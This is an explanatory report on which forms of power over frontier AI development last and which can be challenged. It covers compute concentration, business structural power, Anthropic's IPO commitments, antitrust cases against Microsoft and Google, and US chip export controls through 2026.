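# Power over AI development: which kinds last, and which can be challenged

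## What counts as power over AI development, and how can its durability be compared?

Power over AI development is the ability to change which models AI developers train, how fast they train them, what safeguards they use, and when they release them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, make most of these decisions in private. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But they depend on suppliers who sell or rent them computing equipment, investors who fund them, researchers who could work elsewhere, and governments that can change the laws they operate under. Each of these groups has some power over AI development, and so does anyone who can sway them, such as a newspaper or a campaign group.

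Power over AI development varies in how long it lasts. A president can quickly cancel a predecessor's order, while a company that owns a large share of the world's AI chips will still own them after the next election. States can regulate markets and cut off strategic supplies, while a handful of companies decide what gets built. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that states and AI companies hold different kinds of power and have little reason to use them towards a common end.

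### What AI developers need

| Input | Who controls access | What they can do with that control |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs models) | Chip designers and manufacturers, cloud companies, governments that license exports | Refuse, ration or reprice it |
| Capital | Investors, large technology companies | Withhold money or attach conditions |
| Skilled staff | The staff themselves; governments, through visas | Leave, or refuse a project |
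| Data | Publishers, platforms, users | Sue, license or block collection |
| Energy | Utilities, grid operators, local authorities | Delay or refuse a connection |
| Legal permission | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Ban, license, fine |
| Customers | Businesses, governments, the public | Buy elsewhere or set contract terms |

The best measurements are of compute. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which doesn't count smuggled chips or capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud providers. But Epoch AI's *Frontier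 labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, with OpenAI at 10% to 15%. The cloud companies therefore have plenty of other uses for their chips, while a developer that needs compute on this scale has only a few possible suppliers.

There are even fewer suppliers further up the supply chain. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists the Dutch company ASML as the only producer of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. A stage like this is a chokepoint, meaning that so few suppliers control it that they or their governments can deny others access.

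Capital for AI development comes overwhelmingly from private sources. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal money for nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle that reinforces this advantage, in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and those customers' payments finance more infrastructure.

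Governments have more than one role in the table, and they can use one role to win a dispute in another. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, even while its Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. Segal reads the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other companies.

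### Levers, holders, durability and contestability

A lever is a specific means of changing what AI developers do, such as a law, a boycott or a chip export rule. Its holder is the person or body that can use it.

Durability is how long a lever keeps working without its holder having to win it again. Political scientists have debated the term mostly in relation to laws and public programmes. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a 2020 book on European climate policy by Andrew Jordan and Brendan Moore, summarises the competing definitions. Some scholars consider only how long a policy keeps its original form, others ask whether it can resist erosion, and a few require it to grow stricter over time. Scholars have not agreed on a minimum duration, though many use one electoral cycle. The chapter also distinguishes between a policy's instruments, goals and results, because any one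 of them can fail while the others remain.

Contestability is how easily others can challenge, take over or cancel a lever by legitimate means. A lever can be very durable even when control of it is highly contestable. The American presidency, for example, has existed since 1789, and voters have replaced its holder dozens of times. People tolerate such a powerful office partly because they can remove whoever holds it. An advocate who helps strengthen an office also strengthens it for the next occupant. A lever can also be hard to contest but short-lived. Nobody can repeal a wave of public anger or appeal against it, but it may be gone in a month.

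Durability is not good in itself. *The Quest for Durability* points out that environmentalists have spent decades fighting long-lived farm and transport policies that lock in pollution. A bad AI rule with loyal beneficiaries would be just as hard to remove.

### Structural, instrumental and discursive power

The textbook definition of power comes from Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In *The Power of Business*, Fuchs and Lederer (2007) treat this as only one kind of power and add two more.

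Instrumental power is influence gained by deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donations or campaigning. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI or Microsoft taking part in negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

Structural power is influence that comes from others' dependence on one's investment or supplies, without any lobbying. Companies do not have to threaten to move jobs elsewhere, because officials can anticipate it. In Singapore, the technology industry contributed 17.7% of GDP in 2024, and Singh and Reuel suggest that such dependence lets AI companies deter strict oversight simply because they could relocate. Tasha Fairfield, who studied a 2014 tax reform in Chile, ties structural power to what policymakers expect business to do, and finds that elections and popular mobilization can counteract it. If she is right, structural power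 can shrink when officials stop believing that companies will leave, even if no data centre has moved.

Some writers use the term more broadly. The political economist Susan Strange used it to mean the ability to shape the whole setting in which states and firms operate. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) comes close to that when it treats control of computing infrastructure as deciding who can develop advanced models at all. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing durability because it separates dependence, which ends when someone finds another supplier, from persuasion, which ends differently.

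Discursive power is influence over how people understand an issue. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, and governments on several continents set up safety institutes. Within two years Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and the 2025 summit was about "AI Action". Chesterman reports that many attendees described that summit as closer to a trade show. A new name changes which questions sound reasonable at the next meeting, even though it changes no company's legal duties. Fuchs and Lederer call the discursive power of business potentially fragile because it depends on the public's trust, but they also think it is hard to contest because it is so diffuse.

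The scheme grew out of research on companies, so it has no obvious place for a regulator that simply orders a developer to stop. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) sorts power into five types (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical). Its "authoritative" type, which works through democratic institutions and law, covers such orders. Legal authority should therefore be added to the scheme's three kinds of power.

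The second weakness is that the evidence is uneven. Srivastava and Bullock (2024) note in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* that instrumental power is the easiest kind to observe. Lobbying leaves records of spending and meetings, which an unspoken threat does not, so a count of visible activity will tend to overrate lobbyists. Heavy lobbying may even be a sign of weakness, since Fuchs and Lederer observe that business can lobby harder to make up for weak structural power. A company may spend heavily on politics because nobody much fears that it will leave.

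### Four tests for any lever

*Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (Patashnik and Weaver, 2020) uses the Affordable Care Act as its case to criticize policy analysts for usually asking whether a measure can pass, but rarely whether it will build a constituency that keeps it in place. *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) looks for "sticky" interventions, which entrench support and cover more people over time. Both papers are about government policy, but the same reasoning applies to a cloud contract or a staff petition. Four questions cover most of what is needed to compare durability.

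Levers of power over AI development can be compared by who can reverse them. A president acting alone can withdraw an executive order, while repealing a federal statute normally takes both houses of Congress and a presidential signature. A company can usually withdraw its own promises.

One way to compare durability is to ask what people would lose from a reversal. Research on policy feedback, or how existing policies reshape later politics, is rather discouraging for AI safety rules. US Social Security gave older Americans money and a reason to organize, and they then defended the programme and fought for more. According to *The Quest for Durability*, rules that impose costs on a few firms for a thinly spread benefit tend to produce the opposite reaction, because the firms organize against them while the people who benefit hardly notice. Most AI safety rules are of this second kind, since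 a few rich developers bear the cost and the benefit goes to everyone who is spared an accident.

One way to compare durability is by how much continuing effort each form of power needs. A boycott needs people to keep refusing, and an inspection regime needs a budget every year. Owning chips takes little political effort, but the owner must keep buying new ones because chips age.

One test of how long power will last is whether its target can find a substitute. Richard Emerson's sociology paper *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) argues that one party depends more on another when it wants what the other controls more, and less when it can get the same thing elsewhere more easily. American limits on chip sales to China show the effect of substitutes. After official Nvidia exports paused, Huawei became the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated performance, according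 to Epoch AI. The total remained small, so the substitute was only partial.

The answers to these questions can conflict for the same form of power. An export rule may be easy for a president to cancel and still severely restrict its target while in force, because the target has no other supplier. A company charter may be very hard to amend and yet change little if investors can move their money to a competitor without one.

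### A worked example: an order and a statute

The figures below are unmeasured assumptions, chosen to show how small differences compound. Suppose that half of all elections bring in a government hostile to some AI rule. That government cancels the rule with probability 0.6 if it is an executive order (a form of executive action, which a president or agency takes without a new law), and with probability 0.1 if it is a statute (a law that a legislature has passed).

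The chance that the rule survives one election is 1 minus the product of the chance that a hostile government wins and the chance that such a government cancels the rule. For the order this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and for the statute 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. If elections are independent, the chance of surviving several is the chance of surviving one, raised to the power of the number of elections.

| Elections | Executive order survives | Statute survives |
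|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 | 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17 | 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 |

The order and the statute look fairly similar after one election, but after three the order is probably gone and the statute is probably still there. With elections every four years, the order has an even chance of lasting about eight years and the statute about 54.

Statutes last longer than orders but are harder to get. Suppose an advocate can either have the order for certain or try for a statute that may not pass, and cares only about what is in force after three elections. The order has a 0.34 chance of lasting that long, and the statute, if passed, has a 0.86 chance. The statute is therefore the better choice if its chance of passing exceeds 0.34 ÷ 0.86, or about 40%. An advocate who expects the danger to arrive within two years should give that threshold little weight and take the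 order.

The weakest assumption is that election results are independent, because parties often win several in a row. In the extreme case, either all three governments are hostile or none is. The order's average chance of survival then rises to 0.53, but it is safe under friendly governments and has about a 0.06 chance under hostile ones. The statute's average stays at 0.86, with a 0.73 chance under hostile governments. Durability matters most when governments are hostile, and in that case the gap between the order and the statute is wider than the simple calculation suggests.

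### What survival on paper leaves out

The calculation treats a rule as either in force or repealed. Joannah Luetjens writes in *On the Durability of Policy Reforms* that a hard-won reform can be "repealed, amended, underfunded", but the table shows only repeal.

The quickest way for a government to stop a rule from having any effect is to not enforce it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced models. Chesterman recounts that the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping and adapting the controls on advanced chips. A government can ignore a statute too. If a hostile government has a 0.9 chance of leaving a statute in place, but would ignore it in half of those cases, the chance that the statute has any practical effect under that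 government drops from 0.9 to 0.45. A later government can still revive an ignored statute without another vote, which it can't do with a repealed one.

Weakening a law by amendment is harder to spot than repealing it. A legislature can raise a threshold, add an exemption or delay a deadline without changing the law's title. If we check only whether the law still exists, we will count it as having survived. It is better to check whether the rule still requires developers to do something they would otherwise skip.

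Technical change can make a rule ineffective without any political decision. This is a form of drift, which *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) classes among the hidden forms of institutional change. The standard example of drift is a welfare benefit that loses value because nobody updates the law to account for inflation. According to *Advanced AI Governance*, American export controls on high-performance computers struggled to keep pace with the hardware during the Cold War. A rule that applies only to models above a fixed amount of training compute could become ineffective in the same way once developers learn to get dangerous capabilities from less compute.

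The usual remedy is to let an agency update the details, but an official who can lower a threshold to keep up with the technology can also raise it until it applies to no one.

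## How durable is the power of AI companies, investors and cloud providers?

Companies keep their power from one election to the next, but a competitor, a change in technology or a court order can take it away. The best-known account of business power is *Politics and Markets* (1977) by the political scientist Charles Lindblom.

### Why governments defer to investors

Lindblom compared the market to a prison for policymakers. He argued that in a market economy private firms decide where, when and how much to invest, and they invest only if they expect a profit. If they hold back, jobs and wages fall, and voters punish the politicians in office. Politicians who foresee this protect profits without being asked. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, describe the pressure as automatic, because it comes from thousands of separate investment decisions and needs no organised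 campaign.

Lindblom did not think that business always wins. Marsh, Akram and Birkett (2016), in *The Structural Power of Business*, point out that he thought governments held things that companies need, including legitimacy and control over policy. He expected the two sides to bargain.

Critics objected that market economies regulate business in very different ways, which would be surprising if the market constrained them all equally. Hacker and Pierson reply that structural power varies, depending on whether officials believe a company would take its money elsewhere. A company whose assets cannot move therefore has less of it. Structural power also depends on which level of government decides. Companies can move between American states much more easily than they can leave the country, so state officials have more to fear than federal ones.

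Their evidence comes from the history of American welfare policy. Before the 1930s state governments made most social policy, and they worried constantly about losing business to neighbouring states. By 1929 only six states had pension laws, and about 1,000 people nationwide received old-age assistance. Laws to compensate injured workers spread quickly in the same period, but most employers wanted those laws. Then the Great Depression moved the decisions to Washington, where employers could no longer take advantage of competition between states, and Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935. Business later recovered some of its influence but never undid the law. Employers had held this power for decades but lost much of it within a few years because a different level of government took over these decisions.

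Threatening to leave a state gives AI developers only limited power over its laws. A company can build its next data centre elsewhere, but if California regulates any model sold to Californians, the law applies wherever the developer has its offices. To avoid the law, the developer would have to give up its Californian customers, which would cost much more than moving.

### When a company likes the result

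Hacker and Pierson also warn against treating a policy that business likes as proof that business got its way. Companies may have wanted something else and settled for what looked achievable. They may also have come to like a law after it passed, because they adapted to it or because the firms it hurt went out of business. And companies can lose a vote between two mild options but still have been powerful enough to keep the legislature from considering stricter ones.

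*US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) finds Big Tech's influence in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The report comes from Common Wealth, a British think tank that wants governments to break their dependence on these companies. The order did not make developers disclose their training data, and it dealt mostly with harmful uses. Months earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had argued publicly for regulating applications, which is better evidence of influence than the fact that the order suited the companies. But the report also describes the industry as thinking that some regulation was inevitable, so Nadella may have been choosing the least bad option. The order also regulated development itself, by making developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The evidence suggests that companies had some influence over the form of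 the order, but it is much weaker support for the idea that they controlled it.

### Which layers of the industry keep their leaders?

People who study the AI industry often divide it into layers, from chips at the bottom to applications at the top. A common claim is that power lasts longest at the bottom and is easiest to challenge among the companies that train models. The table gives rough market shares to test this. The chip design figure comes from *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The others are estimates by the research firms TrendForce (manufacture), Synergy Research Group (cloud) and Similarweb (chatbots).

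| Layer | Leader and share | Has the leader changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, about 90% of AI accelerators (August 2026) | Not since the current AI boom began |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue (mid-2025) | Not among contract chipmakers, though Intel once had better technology |
| Cloud | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% (late 2025) | No, Amazon has led since it opened the market in 2006 |
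| Models | No stable leader | Several times a year |
| Applications | ChatGPT, about 65% of visits to AI chatbot sites (January 2026), down from 87% a year earlier | Not since 2022 |

Nvidia's high profits give other companies a reason to compete with it, though its position looks very secure. 虎嗅网 reports that a top Nvidia chip costs around $30,000 and that the company's margin is about 75%. Some 150 companies are working on more than 200 designs for AI chips. The most serious challengers are Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle supplied around half of Nvidia's revenue from flagship AI chips between 2023 and 2025, and several of them now design their own chips. Epoch AI finds that Google already holds more AI compute than any other company, mainly because of its in-house chips.

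So far these efforts have not hurt Nvidia much. Google and Amazon still depend heavily on its products, and *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes the company extending its lead from training models to running them. Nvidia has lost the most ground in China, where American export controls helped local suppliers. Domestic chips now have more than half of that market, although *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models.

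Leading chip manufacturers do lose their position, but slowly. Intel had the world's most advanced factories for decades, until delays in the late 2010s let TSMC pass it. A competitor trying to overtake TSMC needs years of work and tens of billions of dollars before it can sell any leading-edge chips.

Cloud companies have also protected themselves by buying into the layers above and below them. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes how the big providers now partner with, invest in and acquire companies throughout the industry that they once dealt with at arm's length. Google, for example, sells compute to Anthropic and competes with it. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Google, Nvidia and five other partners agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).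 Google therefore profits if Claude beats its own Gemini models. A cloud company with investments like these can do well whichever developer is ahead.

Model developers are in a less secure position. On Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes, OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for most of a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. Google took first place that August and Elon Musk's xAI in February 2025, and the lead has kept changing since. Customers can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, so developers also compete on price. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

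Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, add to the pressure. The best of them now come from China. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. Once a customer has downloaded a copy, the developer cannot raise its price or take it back. That reduces the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with the influence of anyone who hopes to make models safer by putting pressure on those two companies.

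Cheap models have not weakened chipmakers in the same way. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its low-cost R1 model in January 2025, investors concluded that the world would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day. But cheaper models made people want to run more of them, and by July Nvidia was worth a record $4 trillion.

The claim about layers is therefore mostly right, with two exceptions. ChatGPT has kept its lead among chatbots even in months when another company had the better model, so habit can matter more than quality at the top of the stack. Rankings also make the model layer look more open than it is, because first place changes mostly among OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. For someone who wants to change how frontier models are built, the small size and stability of this group matter more than which member is ahead in a given month.

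Factories and data centres are expensive, which keeps competitors out, but they are also hard to move, which leaves their owners more exposed to governments. A company can choose freely among sites before it builds but has much less choice afterwards. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in 1971, writing about foreign companies that owned mines and oil fields. If Hacker and Pierson are right about mobility, the owners of existing data centres should have less structural power than their market shares suggest. They regain some of that power because AI chips age quickly and each new round of investment can go elsewhere.

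### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Frontier developers also depend on others, as Anthropic's accounts show. Anthropic had to publish them when it became the first company devoted mainly to frontier models to go public. Nolan reports that its amended filing of November 2026 lists about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

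Anthropic may not have to pay the full $895.4 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of it is subject to conditions or termination rights, and that some payments run to 2045. Without the conditional part, the commitments equal roughly ten years of revenue. However, the total leaves out a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

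Whether Anthropic can afford this depends almost entirely on how fast its revenue grows, because most of the bills would be the same with fast or slow growth. Revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. If it kept growing at 47% a quarter for another year, quarterly revenue would reach about $79 billion, compared with about $25 billion at 10% a quarter.

Anthropic has a sensible reason to sign such contracts. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and mainly blamed compute bought on short-term deals, which costs far more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Signing more long contracts makes it less dependent on expensive short-term suppliers but more dependent on its own future sales. It is not close to running out of money, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit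 at the end of September and then raised a record $81.3 billion in the share sale (Ruwitch, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*).

Suppliers are also becoming more dependent on developers. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to keep growing faster than the world's total in 2026, and thinks the top developers could hold a much larger share of it within a few years. A cloud company that has built data centres for one big customer has a serious problem if that customer stops paying.

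### The sell-off after the 2026 midterms

In November 2026 investors reacted to an election almost as Lindblom described. Democrats won the midterms on 3 November, and voters in ten states backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Two days later the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, their worst day since April 2025 (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) attributes the losses to fear that the new Congress would crack down on AI.

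The selling happened before the new Congress had met. Nobody organised it, and no company had to threaten anyone. President Trump then told Americans that the election result had reduced their retirement savings. Many Americans do own AI shares through pension funds, and NPR credits AI with helping the economy grow at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. Politicians who want to regulate AI now have to expect the same accusation.

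But the scare was short. Nvidia dropped about 9% on the Thursday and gained back about 3% on the Friday. *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%* (Choe, 2026) reports that by 11 November the S&P 500 had recovered nearly all of its losses. A week later, investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic, valuing it at $1.5 trillion. The company had first proposed $70 to $78 a share. Investors would hardly have paid more than that if they had expected regulation to end the AI boom.

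Technology shares fell again later in the month. *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026) lists regulation as one of several reasons, along with inflation, interest rates and doubts about the returns on AI investment. The Nasdaq 100 ended November down 4.6% but was still up more than 7% for the year, according to trend.at's *Wall Street* (2026). Even the fall on 5 November is hard to interpret, because shares had risen the day before, when investors already knew who had won.

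The ballot measures do not fit easily with Hacker and Pierson's theory, which implies that states and towns should be the governments most afraid of losing investment. Voters may have thought they had little to lose. They were worried about electricity bills and water, and a data centre employs few people once it is running. Structural power depends on voters wanting the investment, which companies cannot assume.

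### Too important to restrain, or easier to pressure?

Large commitments could protect AI companies the way size protected banks in 2008. If Anthropic or OpenAI failed, the losses would spread to cloud companies, chipmakers, builders and pension funds, which would all ask the government to prevent the failure. But a company with huge fixed bills also needs its revenue on time, so it is more vulnerable to anyone who can delay a product or cancel a contract.

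Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, argues that states and banks depend on each other, and that researchers who look at only one side of such a relationship will misunderstand it. Countries with bigger financial sectors paid for bigger bailouts, relative to their economies, because they could not let their banks collapse. The same banks made much of their money in the United States and needed to keep access to that market, which gave American regulators power over them.

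For AI, this suggests that a company's large commitments weaken the most severe penalties but strengthen moderate ones. A threat to shut down a company with $895 billion in commitments is not very believable, because the government would share the damage. A threat to hold back one model for three months until the developer fixes a safety problem is much more believable. The delay would barely affect the economy, but the developer would lose sales while still paying for compute.

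Pressure on an AI company helps safety advocates only if whoever applies it wants safer models. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, it put pressure on the company to loosen its restrictions. Investors can push in the same direction. A company that needs fast growth to pay its bills has a strong reason to release a model early, and competitors' price cuts strengthen that reason.

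### Did the courts weaken Microsoft and Google?

Antitrust law is the main legal way to attack a company's market power directly. The US government's cases against Microsoft over Windows and Google over search are among the biggest it has won against technology companies in the past 30 years.

| | Microsoft | Google search |
|---|---|---|
| Government sues | May 1998 | October 2020 |
| Trial judge finds that the company broke the law | April 2000 | August 2024 |
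| Remedy | Settlement, November 2001 | Ruling, September 2025 |
| Time from lawsuit to remedy | About three and a half years | Nearly five years |
| What the company avoided | A break-up | A forced sale of its Chrome browser |

In 2000 the trial judge ordered Microsoft to split in two. An appeals court threw out that order the next year, but agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The settlement stopped Microsoft from punishing computer makers that installed competing software, and made it share the technical information that other companies needed to work with Windows. Parts of it stayed in force until 2011.

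The outcome of the antitrust case against Microsoft came too late for Netscape, the browser company at the centre of the case, which had already lost most of its users. Windows kept its hold on desktop computers for years. Microsoft's power finally shrank because people started computing on the web and on phones, where Windows mattered much less.

The case may still have helped those newer companies. Microsoft could have used Windows and its browser to hold back Google in the early 2000s, but court supervision gave it good reason not to try. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted him and that without it people would be using Windows phones instead of Android. Gates has an obvious interest in blaming the government for a failed product, but a lawsuit can restrain a monopolist by distracting its leaders, even without a court order.

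In the Google case, new technology made the remedy milder. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally kept its search monopoly, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. Google spent $26.3 billion on such deals in 2021. But by the time Mehta chose a remedy, ChatGPT and other chatbots were answering questions that people used to type into Google, and he wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. He refused to make Google sell Chrome and let it keep paying for default placement, as long as the deals were not exclusive. He also ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose about 9% the next day. Google and the Justice Department appealed in early 2026.

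Mehta's reasoning is risky if the new competitors depend on the old monopolist. Google owns more AI compute than anyone else, has a leading model, and supplies and part-owns one of its main competitors. AI could end Google's dominance of search, as phones ended Microsoft's dominance of computing, or it could give Google a second market to dominate. Mehta did allow for the second possibility, and his ban on exclusive deals also covers Gemini, which did not exist when the government sued.

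## How long can control over chips and data-centre sites be kept?

Export controls are one of the fastest ways for a state to change who can train advanced models. A government can stop a shipment of AI chips on the day it publishes a rule, whereas the Google search case took nearly five years to reach a remedy. Local governments have a similar but smaller power, because every data centre needs land, electricity and usually water. How long these powers last depends mostly on how soon the target finds another supplier or site.

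### Why governments can control compute

Compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons. Large-scale training is detectable, because it takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of power. Chips are excludable: a supplier can keep them from a particular customer, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once it leaks. Computing power is quantifiable, so a rule can set a numerical limit. And the supply chain is concentrated in a few companies, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

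A government could use its control of compute to make AI safer. Sastry and colleagues discuss making cloud companies report very large training runs, keeping an international register of AI chips, and requiring several parties to approve a risky run. But governments have mainly used this control to hold back a rival country. An export ban changes who can train a large model, but it sets no safety standard for developers who can still train one.

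The paper also lists ways this control can fail. Some dangerous specialised models don't need much compute, and customers who lose access to chips can smuggle them or build a separate supply chain.

### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described the general pattern in 2019 and called it "weaponized interdependence". They pointed out that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it. Many people had instead expected trade to make countries depend on each other about equally, so that none could bully the rest. Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between the world's banks. American officials searched its records for terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian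 banks under American and European pressure.

AI chips suit this kind of coercion well. Nvidia is an American company, and the United States also claims legal authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. TSMC therefore has to follow American export rules even in Taiwan.

But each time a country uses a chokepoint, its targets have more reason to pay for substitutes, and other countries see that they could be next. In 2010 China held back rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, from Japan during a dispute over islands. Japan responded by funding an Australian mining company, Lynas, and over the following decade it cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. This reduced China's power over Japan, though China remained the main supplier.

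### American export controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines for making them. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that fell under the limits. The administration tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with them.

| Date | Who acted | What changed | Direction |
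|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden administration | Restricts top AI chips and chipmaking machines | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Biden administration | Covers the chips Nvidia had redesigned for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Biden administration | Adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden administration | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
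| April 2025 | Trump administration | Requires a licence for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump administration | Announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Trump administration | Agrees to license H20 sales again | Looser |
| December 2025 | President Trump | Says Nvidia may sell China the stronger H200, with 25% going to the US government | Looser |
| November 2026 | Trump administration | Restricts remote access to chips in other countries | Tighter |

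The Trump administration changed the direction of export controls twice, in May 2025 and in November 2026. Its arrival in January 2025 did not immediately help China, since its first major move on chips was to restrict the H20 as well. Export controls have therefore been less stable than the earlier comparison of an order with a statute suggested, since that comparison assumed that only a new government cancels a rule.

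Companies have little hope of overturning these rules in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the rules from most of the judicial review that other federal rules face. Persuading the president works better. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump shortly before the company announced that H20 sales could resume.

The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after the administration stopped supporting it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that this left companies unsure which parts still applied. A November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the export classification for the weights of trained models, but kept the provision that applies American controls to foreign-made chips worldwide.

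### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in a data centre abroad. A new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or any other country under an American arms embargo.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer reaches the limit at roughly 760 H100s, a tiny number by the standards of frontier training. Compute at linked sites is counted together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. The rule also covers chips that left the United States before it existed, if their owner later starts renting them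 to Chinese customers. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, normally writes export rules. In announcing this one, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. BIS probably lost an argument inside the government, given that it publicly credited its own rule to two other bodies. The timing also suggests outside pressure. The rule came less than two weeks after Democrats won the midterms, and Morrison Foerster mentions predictions that Congress would examine the administration's chip policy closely.

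### What Congress may add

Members of both parties want stricter export controls than the president has kept in place. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump on the controls during his September meeting with Xi Jinping. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his chip bill into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July.

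In early December the final version of the defence bill looked likely to include three chip measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had backed them for the first time. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, sets out what they would do:

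- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching rules.

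Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure included in it is much more likely to become law than one introduced on its own. The measure can still be dropped at the last minute. Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the 2025 bill.

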